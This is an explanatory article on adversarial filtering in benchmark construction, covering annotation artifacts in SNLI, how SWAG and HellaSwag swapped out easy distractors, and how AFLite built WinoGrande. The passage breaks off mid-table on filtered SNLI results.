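# Adversarial filtering of benchmark questions and what filtered benchmarks measure

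## Why benchmark builders began to filter their questions

Adversarial filtering is a method of building AI tests in which a model helps choose the questions. The builder runs a model on draft material and removes what it gets right too easily. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced the method under this name in 2018 to stop models from scoring well for the wrong reasons. Several well-known tests of language models were built with it or with closely related methods.

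### The parts of a test question

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare methods. The dataset is usually a large set of questions, and the metric is usually accuracy, the percentage of right answers. The set also has a name, such as "commonsense inference", and readers take accuracy as a measure of what the name describes.

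*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question opens "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" and offers four endings. The correct one is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the other three, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd. An item consists of the opening, the four endings, and the answer key, which records the correct ending. The three wrong endings are called distractors. Someone who picks endings at random will get a quarter of the items right, so chance accuracy is 25%, and a score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds that.

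Most of the models that researchers tested on SWAG in 2018 were first trained on it. A trained classifier learns to sort inputs into categories (here, right and wrong endings) by adjusting itself on many examples with the answers attached. SWAG has 73,000 items for training and another 20,000 for the final test. Because all of them come from the same source, the two sets can share accidental patterns. If right endings tend to be a word or two shorter than wrong ones, a classifier can learn this from the training items and use it on the test without understanding the events described. A person who checks the items will probably miss the pattern because, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out, people look at examples one by one and such patterns show only in the aggregate.

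### Clues in the wording

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or could be either true or false (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders used photo captions as premises and paid online crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each caption, one for each label.

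One caption in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for any of them. Each sentence fits the assignment, but workers had to write such sentences quickly, and they fell into the same habits. They made the caption vaguer to get an entailment, added a motive to get a neutral sentence, and put in a "not" to get a contradiction.

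Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much those habits reveal about the correct label. They trained fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They called the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts. An artifact here is a pattern in the wording of items that makes it possible to find the correct answer without the ability being tested.

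Some words in a hypothesis are clues to its label. "Nobody" and "never" suggest contradiction. So does "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. The instructions to the workers may have caused some of these patterns. Their sample answers turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors" for entailment and had puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, and "animal", "outdoors" and clauses of purpose all turned out to be clues to those same labels.

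In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check with a neural network on ten datasets. Given only the hypothesis, the network reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets. The other four were also the smallest, so they may have had too few examples containing clues for the network to learn them.

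Models that receive both sentences may also exploit the workers' habits. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 86.5% on SNLI. When they split the test in two, it scored 93.4% on the items that fastText, a simple word-based classifier, had answered correctly without the premise, and 72.7% on the rest. On those figures, roughly 63 of its 86.5 points came from the first group. The model could have earned those points by inference or by exploiting the workers' habits, so 86.5% is not a measure of inference without further evidence about how the model reached its answers.

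Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, looked for such evidence. They took SNLI items that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier with access to both sentences had answered correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on the ordinary data with its artifacts, mostly changed its answers to match the new premises. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes on SNLI, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts, which could not have been determined from its original score alone.

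Researchers call this sort of check a partial-input test. They hide part of every item, train a new model on the rest, and measure how far its accuracy rises above chance. A low result doesn't rule out shortcuts in the full items. Feng and colleagues made a mock version of SNLI in which the premise was the name of the label and every hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model with the full input can read the answer from the premise. They found a milder effect in the real data. When they also gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT, a language model from 2018, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun on its own looks useless to a person.

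A high result can also mislead. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees four options (Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can) but no question. The model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the missing question is probably about recycling, in which case it has more or less shown the ability the item was meant to test.

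Having language models write benchmark items has not removed the clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model on answer options without the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test that draws on human exams, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, where chance is 10%.

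### Selecting against a model

Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance the clues across the labels or give crowd workers different instructions. Many builders have instead used a model's successes and failures to choose what goes into the test, and they have done so in three ways.

Replacing distractors changes an item's wrong answers but keeps its opening and correct answer. A language model, the generator, writes many candidate wrong answers, and those that a filter model easily tells from the correct answer are replaced with others. SWAG was built this way in direct response to the findings on SNLI, and it succeeded by the measure on which SNLI had done poorly. FastText, which scored 67.0% on SNLI, scored 29.0% on SWAG.

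One way to filter a benchmark is to delete the items whose answers a model predicts most reliably. This shortens the test but leaves the wording of the remaining items unchanged. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) studied AFLite, the best-known procedure of this kind, which deletes items in repeated rounds. Simpler versions are still in use. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that assist scientists, excluded every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet answered correctly. Deletion can also create new clues, as Gururangan and colleagues noted in 2018. If a builder deletes all the contradictions that contain the word "no", the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral sentences, so it becomes a clue that a sentence is not a contradiction.

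In human adversarial writing, a person drafts items until the model answers one wrongly, and other people check that the writer's own answer is right. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected inference items this way over three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last. Writers had up to five tries per item in the first round and ten in the later rounds. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked academics for questions that the leading models of the day could not answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, and expert review reduced these to 2,500.

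Benchmark builders had different reasons for filtering. Zellers and colleagues wanted to remove stylistic clues. The HeurekaBench team worried that models would answer from memory of their training text. Phan and colleagues faced saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the ceiling that a test no longer separates them; leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Their remedies were much the same, in that they counted a model's right answer against the item. A right answer may come from a clue in the wording, but it may also come from the ability the test is supposed to measure. Gururangan and colleagues also saw this problem in SNLI, where some items are easy because a dog is an animal, and knowing that is part of inference.

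The common summary of these methods, that builders kept whatever the model got wrong, is accurate for the first round of Adversarial NLI but wrong elsewhere. That round's test set holds only items that BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, had failed, so BERT-Large scores 0% on it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used BERT-Large as the filter model for a harder successor to SWAG. BERT-Large still had the best result of any model they tried on the finished test, scoring 47.3% where chance is 25%. The filter had changed wrong endings without deleting the items that BERT-Large could answer, and on much of the material BERT-Large's accuracy stopped falling at around 40%. Human checkers then removed wrong endings that sounded realistic, which made the test easier for BERT-Large again.

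The slogan is also inaccurate for the other tests, though less so. A HeurekaBench question passed the automatic filter even if one of the two models answered it correctly. In Humanity's Last Exam, a multiple-choice question could pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing, so one of them could still be right. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so a model may correctly guess the second time.

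So the filter model's own score on the finished test can lie anywhere from zero to well above chance, depending on the procedure. On that first round of Adversarial NLI, where BERT-Large gets nothing right, RoBERTa scored 47.6% after training on the same two inference datasets, against a chance level of 33%. RoBERTa is the stronger model, and some of the gap may reflect greater skill at inference. Some of it may exist only because the writers had targeted BERT's mistakes and not RoBERTa's. The same doubt applies to every test whose questions were selected using a model, because its scores may reflect how much the tested model differs from the filter model rather than the ability the test is named for.

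## How SWAG and HellaSwag replaced easy wrong answers

SWAG and its successor HellaSwag use the same procedure. A generator produces far more wrong endings than the test needs, a filter model repeatedly removes those it can distinguish from the real ending, and crowd workers check the rest. The two tests differ in their generator and filter models and in their source text.

### From captions to candidate endings

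Zellers and colleagues built SWAG from pairs of consecutive captions for YouTube clips and films, without using the videos themselves. A parser split the second caption after its subject. The first caption plus that subject became the opening of an item, and the rest became the correct ending. In one pair, the first caption describes a mixer creaming butter, and the second is "Sugar is added to the mixing bowl". The opening stops at "Sugar", and the correct ending is "is added to the mixing bowl".

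The correct answers came from people who were describing real events, not writing for a test. The distractors came from a language model called an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. It learned first from books and then from the captions, and it wrote 1,023 different endings for each opening. Zellers and colleagues trained five copies on different parts of the captions, so that no copy had seen the real endings of the openings it was completing. They also avoided beam search, a way of generating text that looks for the most probable wording, because its output would have been easy to tell from real captions.

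### One round of the filter

At any moment, nine of an opening's 1,023 generated endings serve as its distractors. A round of filtering changes some of them:

1. The program splits the openings at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. It trains the filter model on the 80% to give real endings high scores and generated endings low ones.
3. For each opening in the 20%, the filter model scores the real ending and the nine distractors. A distractor is easy if it scores below the real ending.
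4. The program swaps two easy distractors for unused endings with higher scores.
5. It draws a new random split and starts again, until the filter's accuracy settles near chance.

The split keeps the filter model from succeeding by remembering which endings were real in the openings it trained on. On new openings, it has to rely on patterns that carry over from one item to another, and a test-taker could exploit those patterns too. Drawing a fresh split each round also keeps the distractors from being hard for only one division of the data. An opening lands in the 20% about once every five rounds. SWAG's filter ran for roughly 140 rounds, so a typical opening was eligible for swapping nearly 30 times.

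The sugar example shows what one round does. The table lists three distractors instead of nine for brevity. The scores and the ending about the glass are invented. The other endings come from an illustration by Zellers and colleagues.

| Ending after "Sugar" | Filter's score | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | 0.60 | correct ending | correct ending |
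| is put on top of the vegetables | 0.40 | distractor | distractor |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | 0.25 | distractor | removed |
| is putting vegetable fruits | 0.10 | distractor | removed |
| is placed in the oven | 0.65 | unused | distractor |
| is poured into a tall glass | 0.45 | unused | distractor |

Before the round, the filter model gets this item right because the mixing bowl ending has the highest score. Afterwards, the oven ending scores higher and the model gets the item wrong. A person who has baked a cake would still choose the bowl. The ending about vegetables is also easy to rule out, but it stays because a round replaces only two distractors.

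The glass scores below the mixing bowl, so the filter model can still tell that it is wrong. The published algorithm accepts it anyway, because a new distractor only has to outscore the one it replaces. The text of SWAG's paper describes a stricter rule, under which the filter model must misclassify the new distractor. Only the oven would meet that rule. The difference probably matters little over many rounds, because the next time this opening lands in the 20%, a newly trained filter model scores the glass again and the program can replace it.

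### What "adversarial" means here

Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial to a model if the model generalises badly on it, even when the training and test items come from the same source. Suppose the dataset *D* has *N* items, each with an input *x* and a correct label *y*. The model *f* has adjustable parameters θ, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as its predictions get worse. They define

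$$I(D,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\theta_i^*},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big),\qquad \theta_i^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L\big(f_\theta,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

For each item in the dataset, the model *f* is trained on all the others, and its loss is measured on that item. *I* is the average of these losses, and the dataset is adversarial to *f* if *I* is expected to be high.

Trying every set of distractors to find the best one is impossible in practice, because there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to pick nine endings from 1,023 for a single opening. The swapping procedure instead raises *I* a little at a time.

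The definition is relative to a model *f*, so a dataset can be adversarial to one family of models, with a high value of *I*, and still be easy for another.

### Why SWAG's filters judged only style

SWAG's filter model was an ensemble of four small networks whose outputs a further network merged into one score:

- One received the lengths of the opening and the ending, along with several measures of how predictable a language model found the text.
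- Another averaged numerical representations of the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order.
- A third looked for telling runs of two to five words.
- The last read the second sentence with only the 100 most common words left in place. A part-of-speech label such as "noun" stood in for every other word, so this network saw the grammar and little of the content.

None of these features should help predict what happens next in a video, so Zellers and colleagues could treat any success with them as a sign of artifacts. They considered also counting events that are unlikely whatever came before, such as riding a horse using a hose, because a model can reject them without reading the opening. They decided against this and filtered only on style.

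That restraint made sense because SWAG was supposed to test the sort of knowledge needed to reject the ending, in this case about horses and hoses. A filter model with that knowledge would have removed the distractors that require it. The drawback is that any pattern too subtle for the four small networks could survive, and Zellers and colleagues said that some probably had.

The ensemble's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. The SWAG researchers measured it in each round before making that round's swaps, so the fall means that distractors chosen earlier also fooled a newly trained filter. To save computing time, they filtered with only the network that used length and predictability for the first 100 rounds. The ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three networks joined the filtering, which suggests that distractors selected against one kind of model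 can stay easy for models that look at other features.

### Checking SWAG with people

A distractor that gets past a filter model may be a good answer. To catch such cases, Zellers and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw an opening with six endings: the real one and five of the nine that had survived filtering. They marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

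Workers ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, and it became an item's correct answer only in those cases. They also judged a third of the generated endings likely. Many SWAG items therefore have several possible endings, of which the correct answer is the most natural, and a test-taker who picks another has not necessarily misunderstood the scene. Workers mostly agreed on the first 1,000 openings, and after that a single worker judged each opening.

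When a worker preferred a generated ending and ranked the real one second, Zellers and colleagues added a training item in which the generated ending counted as correct. These make up 25,618 of SWAG's 113,557 items, but none are in the test set.

Five workers answered 100 finished items to provide a human score. A single worker got 82.8% right, and a majority vote of the five got 88%. With so few items, the 88% could easily be off by six points in either direction. The best model scored 59.2%. It combined ESIM, a network designed for inference tasks, with ELMo, which represents each word based on the words around it.

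Even at launch, there were signs that SWAG contained more clues than its filter could detect. A network using ELMo scored about 43% when it saw only the endings, well above chance. Part of that score may reflect legitimate knowledge, as in the horse-and-hose example. But the filter ensemble had performed almost at chance on the same material, so either way the stronger network was using information that the filter had missed.

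### What HellaSwag changed

BERT soon passed 86% on SWAG, so Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag. They kept the filtering algorithm but changed the generator, the filter model and much of the text.

HellaSwag changed the generator because even a strong filter model could not make hard questions from weak distractors. When the filtering procedure used BERT-Large on endings from SWAG's old generator, the model's accuracy levelled off at about 75%. Swapping endings could not help much because nearly all of those in the pool were easy for BERT-Large to rule out. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, its accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them.

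In each round, HellaSwag trained the original BERT-Large afresh on that round's split. If training failed and BERT-Large did no better than chance, HellaSwag skipped that round's swaps, because a filter model that has learned nothing cannot separate easy distractors from hard ones.

SWAG restricted its filters mostly to stylistic cues. HellaSwag used BERT-Large, which reads the opening together with the ending, so the algorithm could also replace distractors that BERT-Large rejected using knowledge of the event described. A low score for the filter model is therefore harder to interpret on HellaSwag than on SWAG.

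The new text in HellaSwag came from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Zellers and colleagues collected 80,000 passages, each with an opening of up to three sentences and a continuation. They kept SWAG's captions of YouTube clips, which came from the ActivityNet collection, and dropped its film descriptions.

HellaSwag used WikiHow text to test endings of different lengths. Before filtering, BERT-Large's accuracy was 70–90% at every length tested. Filtering reduced it to 35% for endings of one sentence, about 40% for two and about 50% for three. A longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT-Large can detect.

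People notice those mistakes too, so very short endings were not the answer. The ActivityNet endings averaged 13 tokens (words or pieces of words). After filtering, BERT-Large did no better than chance on them, but people found them hard too. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens, and people found them almost trivial. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences in search of what they called a "Goldilocks zone", in which the generator produces enough nonsense for people to spot but the filter model still misses much of it. The choice is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete because they reported BERT-Large's accuracy for all three lengths of WikiHow ending and human accuracy only for the two-sentence version.

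### How human validation reshaped HellaSwag

The filtered ActivityNet material was not yet a usable test because people picked the real ending only 60% of the time, which means many distractors were as good as the real ending or better. BERT-Large scored 25.5% on the same material, partly because some items had no clear answer, so its low score overstates how well the filter worked.

Zellers and colleagues fixed this over several rounds of checking. Workers saw the real ending and five distractors, as they had for SWAG. The team kept the three distractors that workers liked least and replaced the other two. It gave more weight to choices by workers with a good record of picking real endings. Changing the distractors couldn't help when workers disliked the real ending itself, so the team ranked the openings by how confident it was that workers would choose the real ending, and kept the top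 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

| Part of HellaSwag | People, before validation | People, finished test | BERT-Large, before validation | BERT-Large, finished test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 60% | 94.0% | 25.5% | 51.7% |
| WikiHow | 93.5% | 96.5% | 41.1% | 45.0% |

BERT-Large's accuracy on ActivityNet doubled. Some of that increase may be due to longer training, since Zellers and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data for its final score and three during filtering. But its accuracy also rose during validation, as expected when workers remove realistic distractors. ActivityNet was the harder part for BERT-Large before validation, but ended up the easier one.

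On the full HellaSwag test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The human score is based on the majority vote of five workers on 200 items from each source, weighted by the size of the two parts. The way the test was built widened the 48-point gap, so it shouldn't be read as the distance between human and machine common sense in 2019. The filter kept wrong endings that BERT-Large had trouble distinguishing from the real one, and validation kept openings and wrong endings for which people chose the real ending. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of captions and how-to articles.

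Later measurements suggest that the human score of 95.6% is somewhat generous. *PerCoR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard et al., 2025) found that people got 90% right on a sample of 200 HellaSwag items, though it used different annotators and a simpler procedure, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Validation also missed some bad items. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025), a language model checked the validation set and flagged 8.0% of the items as having more than one correct option.

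### What the launch scores could and could not show

HellaSwag was hard for every model that Zellers and colleagues tried in 2019. GPT, which had generated the distractors, scored 41.7%. ESIM with ELMo, which had led on SWAG, fell to 33.3%, and fastText scored 31.6%. All of these models had trained on tens of thousands of HellaSwag items. Half of the test items came from activities and topics absent from the training set. BERT-Large scored 45.0% on those items and 49.7% on familiar ones, while people did equally well on both.

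These results support only the claim that the distractors were hard for the models then available, including some that had not been used in the filtering. Those other models were all weaker than BERT-Large on this test, so their difficulty with the distractors is weak evidence that no clues remained for a better model to use.

Alikhani and colleagues offer some evidence that clues remained. They kept HellaSwag's openings and correct endings but replaced GPT's distractors with real endings from other items, so that people had written every option. They chose these distractors by scoring how close each ending was in meaning to the opening and to the correct ending. They adjusted the score's weights over 30 trials to make GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as inaccurate as possible.

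In the milder version of the new test, human accuracy fell only from 90% to 89.5%, while GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma 3 lost 5–7 points. In a harder version, with wrong endings closer in meaning to the correct one, human accuracy fell 7 points and the two models' accuracy fell 14–16. Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had been relying partly on traces of machine writing in the original wrong endings.

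That may well be so, but the experiment changed two things at once. The new distractors were written by humans, and they also came from a new search for options that confused GPT-4o-mini. Such a search could lower model scores more than human scores even if GPT's old distractors had contained no traces. Gemma's losses are slightly stronger evidence because the search did not target Gemma, although the same options may well confuse both models.

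Zellers and colleagues knew they could not tell from launch scores how HellaSwag would fare against later models, so they tried to estimate it. They tested BERT-Large on versions built with weaker filters. They also plotted existing models' accuracy against the computing time spent training them and extended the line. It reached human accuracy at a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, assuming no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

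That assumption was a large one, and the line was based partly on BERT-Large, whose score the filter was designed to hold down. This may have made extra computing look less useful than it would be for a model not used in the filtering. The leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues lists BERT-Large at 47.3% on 19 May 2019 and RoBERTa at 85.2% on 25 July 2019.

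## How AFLite removes predictable questions

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes the items whose answers simple classifiers most often predict correctly and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike the distractor swapping used for SWAG and HellaSwag, it doesn't require the builder to produce more wrong answers, which is impossible for many tests. Every SNLI item has the same three labels, and a question about what a pronoun refers to has only as many answers as the sentence has candidates. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite in *WINOGRANDE* to build a test of common sense. A year later, Le Bras and colleagues supplied a theory for the method and tried it on existing datasets.

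### Representations and linear classifiers

Before a language model gives an answer, it turns the text into a list of numbers called the text's representation. In the large version of RoBERTa, this list has 1,024 numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, but texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in such a list by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one answer if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Training finds weights that give the right answers on the training items, which takes far less computing than training RoBERTa. RoBERTa computes each item's representation once, and AFLite then retrains only the linear classifiers.

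Le Bras and colleagues first adapted RoBERTa's representations to the task by training the model on a small part of the dataset, which they then set aside. They took the representation from the last layer before RoBERTa's output, so a linear classifier trained on it is close to RoBERTa with a new final step. The filter can therefore use much of what RoBERTa has learned about the task, including things unrelated to artifacts.

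### The algorithm

AFLite repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the items and train a linear classifier on it.
2. Use the classifier to predict the answers to all the other items.
3. Do this many times with new random subsets. For real datasets, the researchers used 64.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
5. Delete the *k* items with the highest scores, as long as they reach a threshold τ, usually 0.75.
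6. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

As in SWAG's filter, no classifier predicts an item it trained on, so a high score has to come from a pattern the item shares with other items.

In this invented example, a dataset has five items with two options each, and each item has received ten predictions. AFLite may delete two items per round, and the threshold is 0.75.

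| Item | Right predictions out of ten | Predictability score | After this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | deleted |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | deleted |
| C | 8 | 0.8 | kept |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | kept |
| E | 2 | 0.2 | kept |

Item C passes the threshold for removal but stays for now, because AFLite can remove only two items per round. In the next round, the classifiers train without A and B. If all three items contained the same clue, the classifiers have fewer examples to learn it from, so C's score might fall to 0.6, in which case C would stay in the benchmark permanently.

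Deleting items can create new clues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. Retraining also helps with this, because classifiers trained in the next round can learn a new clue, and AFLite then deletes some of the items that contain it.

### Representation bias

Le Bras and colleagues describe AFLite as an attempt to minimise what they call representation bias. This is the accuracy one can expect from classifiers that train on part of a dataset and predict the rest, using only a given representation. Let *S* be the set of items, Φ the representation and *M* the type of classifier. *T* is a randomly chosen part of *S*, always of the same size, that the classifier does not train on. Let *f<sub>T</sub>*(*i*) be 1 if the classifier trained on the other items gets item *i* right, and 0 if it gets it wrong. Then

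$$R(\Phi,S,M)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} f_T(i)\right].$$

Computing this directly would mean training a classifier for every possible choice of *T*, and the number of choices grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The formula becomes easier to handle when one asks how much each item contributes. An item has a chance of |*T*|/|*S*| of landing in *T*. When it does, it counts for 1/|*T*| of the accuracy. The two factors multiply to 1/|*S*|, so

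$$R(\Phi,S,M)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{|S|},\qquad p_i=\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f_T(i)\mid i\in T\right].$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predictability of item *i*, which AFLite estimates from its 64 classifiers. Representation bias is therefore the average predictability score across all items. For the five items above, it is 3.4/5, or 0.68. If the scores of C, D and E did not change, deleting A and B would reduce it to 0.5.

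The scores do change, however, so AFLite is only an approximation. The ideal procedure would compare every subset above the minimum size and choose the one with the lowest representation bias, but there are too many subsets to try. AFLite is greedy, meaning that it deletes the items with the highest current scores without checking how their removal will affect the others. Le Bras and colleagues say that such a check would improve the method, but that it worked well enough without one. They also describe two alternatives, deleting one item at a time and choosing items at random with odds that depend on their scores, but they did not test either. Nobody knows how close AFLite's result comes to the best possible subset.

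### How WinoGrande was built

WinoGrande is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions that experts wrote to test common sense. Its questions come in pairs, called twins, that differ by about a word. In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large in the first question and too small in the second. "It" refers to the trophy in the first question and the suitcase in the second. Since twins share almost all their words but have different answers, a model should not be able to find the answer from the words alone.

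Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write such pairs. Each worker had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, so that workers would not repeat themselves. Three other workers then checked each one. A question passed if most of them answered it correctly, found only one option plausible, and could not answer it from the few words around the pronoun.

| Stage | Number of questions |
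|---|---|
| Written by crowd workers | 77,000 |
| Approved by other workers | 53,000 |
| Left after using 6,000 to train RoBERTa | 47,000 |
| Kept by AFLite | 12,282 |

Each linear classifier trained on 10,000 questions. AFLite deleted at most 500 questions per round, so deleting nearly 32,000 must have taken more than 60 rounds. It stopped before reaching the minimum of 10,000 remaining questions, so too few must still have scored 0.75 or higher for it to continue. The final test has 1,767 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the deleted questions as extra training material, for a total of 40,938 training questions.

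AFLite scores each question separately, so it removed the twins of about a third of the surviving questions. These questions no longer have the protection the paired design was supposed to give.

To see whether AFLite had worked, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each representation to a single number and compared questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on single words lowered it only to 2.42. AFLite had therefore removed patterns that the single-word filter missed. But the comparison used the same representation as AFLite, so it could not reveal clues that a different model might find.

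Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide a more independent check in *Back to Square One*. They trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on questions with either the two candidates or the first part of the sentence removed. Chance is 50%, and the model scored 53% both times on WinoGrande but 61% and 65% on the original Winograd questions, which experts wrote. This is good evidence that WinoGrande has fewer clues that let a model answer from part of a question. Some of the difference may be due to workers, who had rejected questions answerable from a few words, rather than to AFLite.

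With the full questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% at launch and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa had trained on all 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had deleted. When it trained only on the 9,248 training questions that survived, it did no better than chance. When it trained on a similar number of questions from the full training set, it scored 74.7%.

The deleted questions helped RoBERTa on the filtered test, so either they taught it something real about common sense or the test still shared clues with them. The failure on the surviving questions is harder to interpret. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa could fail to learn anything from a small set of difficult WinoGrande questions, and that replacing some of them with easy ones fixed this. So the surviving questions may have contained useful information that RoBERTa could not learn to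 use without easier questions.

### Predictable items without artifacts

In one of the deleted questions, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, and the task is to decide which of them was weak. Sakaguchi and colleagues see an artifact here because "could only climb" and "weak" both sound negative, so a model can find the answer by matching the tone. But it is also common sense that weak people tend to climb easier walls. The predictability score can be high whether a classifier matched the tone or used a representation that reflected the facts about climbing.

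Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The task was to tell which of two rings, one inside the other, a point belonged to. A linear classifier cannot do this from the points' positions because no straight line separates the rings. The researchers then added numerical features that revealed the correct ring for 75% of the points. On the version with the widest gap between the rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before AFLite and 50.7% after it. A classifier flexible enough to learn the rings' shape fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

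The experiment shows that AFLite can find a shortcut that nobody has specified in advance. But the case was unusually favourable, because the linear classifiers could use the shortcut but not the real solution. With RoBERTa's representations, they may be able to use both.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should reveal the answer in a test of language understanding, so any word that does is an artifact. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, for example, but a competent reader also considers the words around it. They still find it unsatisfying to delete a whole item because one of its words is a clue. In SNLI, "nobody" almost always indicates a contradiction, so a filter could remove nearly every item that contains it.

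Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the goal of removing predictable questions. A model that has learned that people are usually happy to receive a gift can predict many answers correctly, and a strong enough filter would delete those questions for that reason. Taken to the extreme, filtering would leave nothing in the dataset for a model to learn. Their argument is about training data, but it seems at least as serious for a test. SWAG largely avoided the problem by filtering only on style, whereas RoBERTa's representations also reflect content.

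Someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a problem, because better statistics would not settle it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can be correlated with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label. A feature can also be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would change the label.

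Restricting the filter's information is one way to build in that decision. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) filters the truthfulness test TruthfulQA using only six features of the answers' wording, such as length and negation. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AFLite's loop to questions about images and videos, using a filter that receives only the text. If this filter predicts the answer, the question did not require seeing the image or video. On a video benchmark, deleting 54% of the questions this way widened the gap between a model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 points to more than 14. Deleting the same number at random left the gap about the same. The filter's predictions still don't show whether the model knew the answer or exploited a quirk of the test, but both are unwanted in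 a test of vision.

### What happened to SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI using RoBERTa's representations and kept 92,000 of about 550,000 training items. They also filtered the evaluation items. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column is for models trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items and tested on the unfiltered evaluation items.

| | Full SNLI | Random training subset | Filtered SNLI |
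|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
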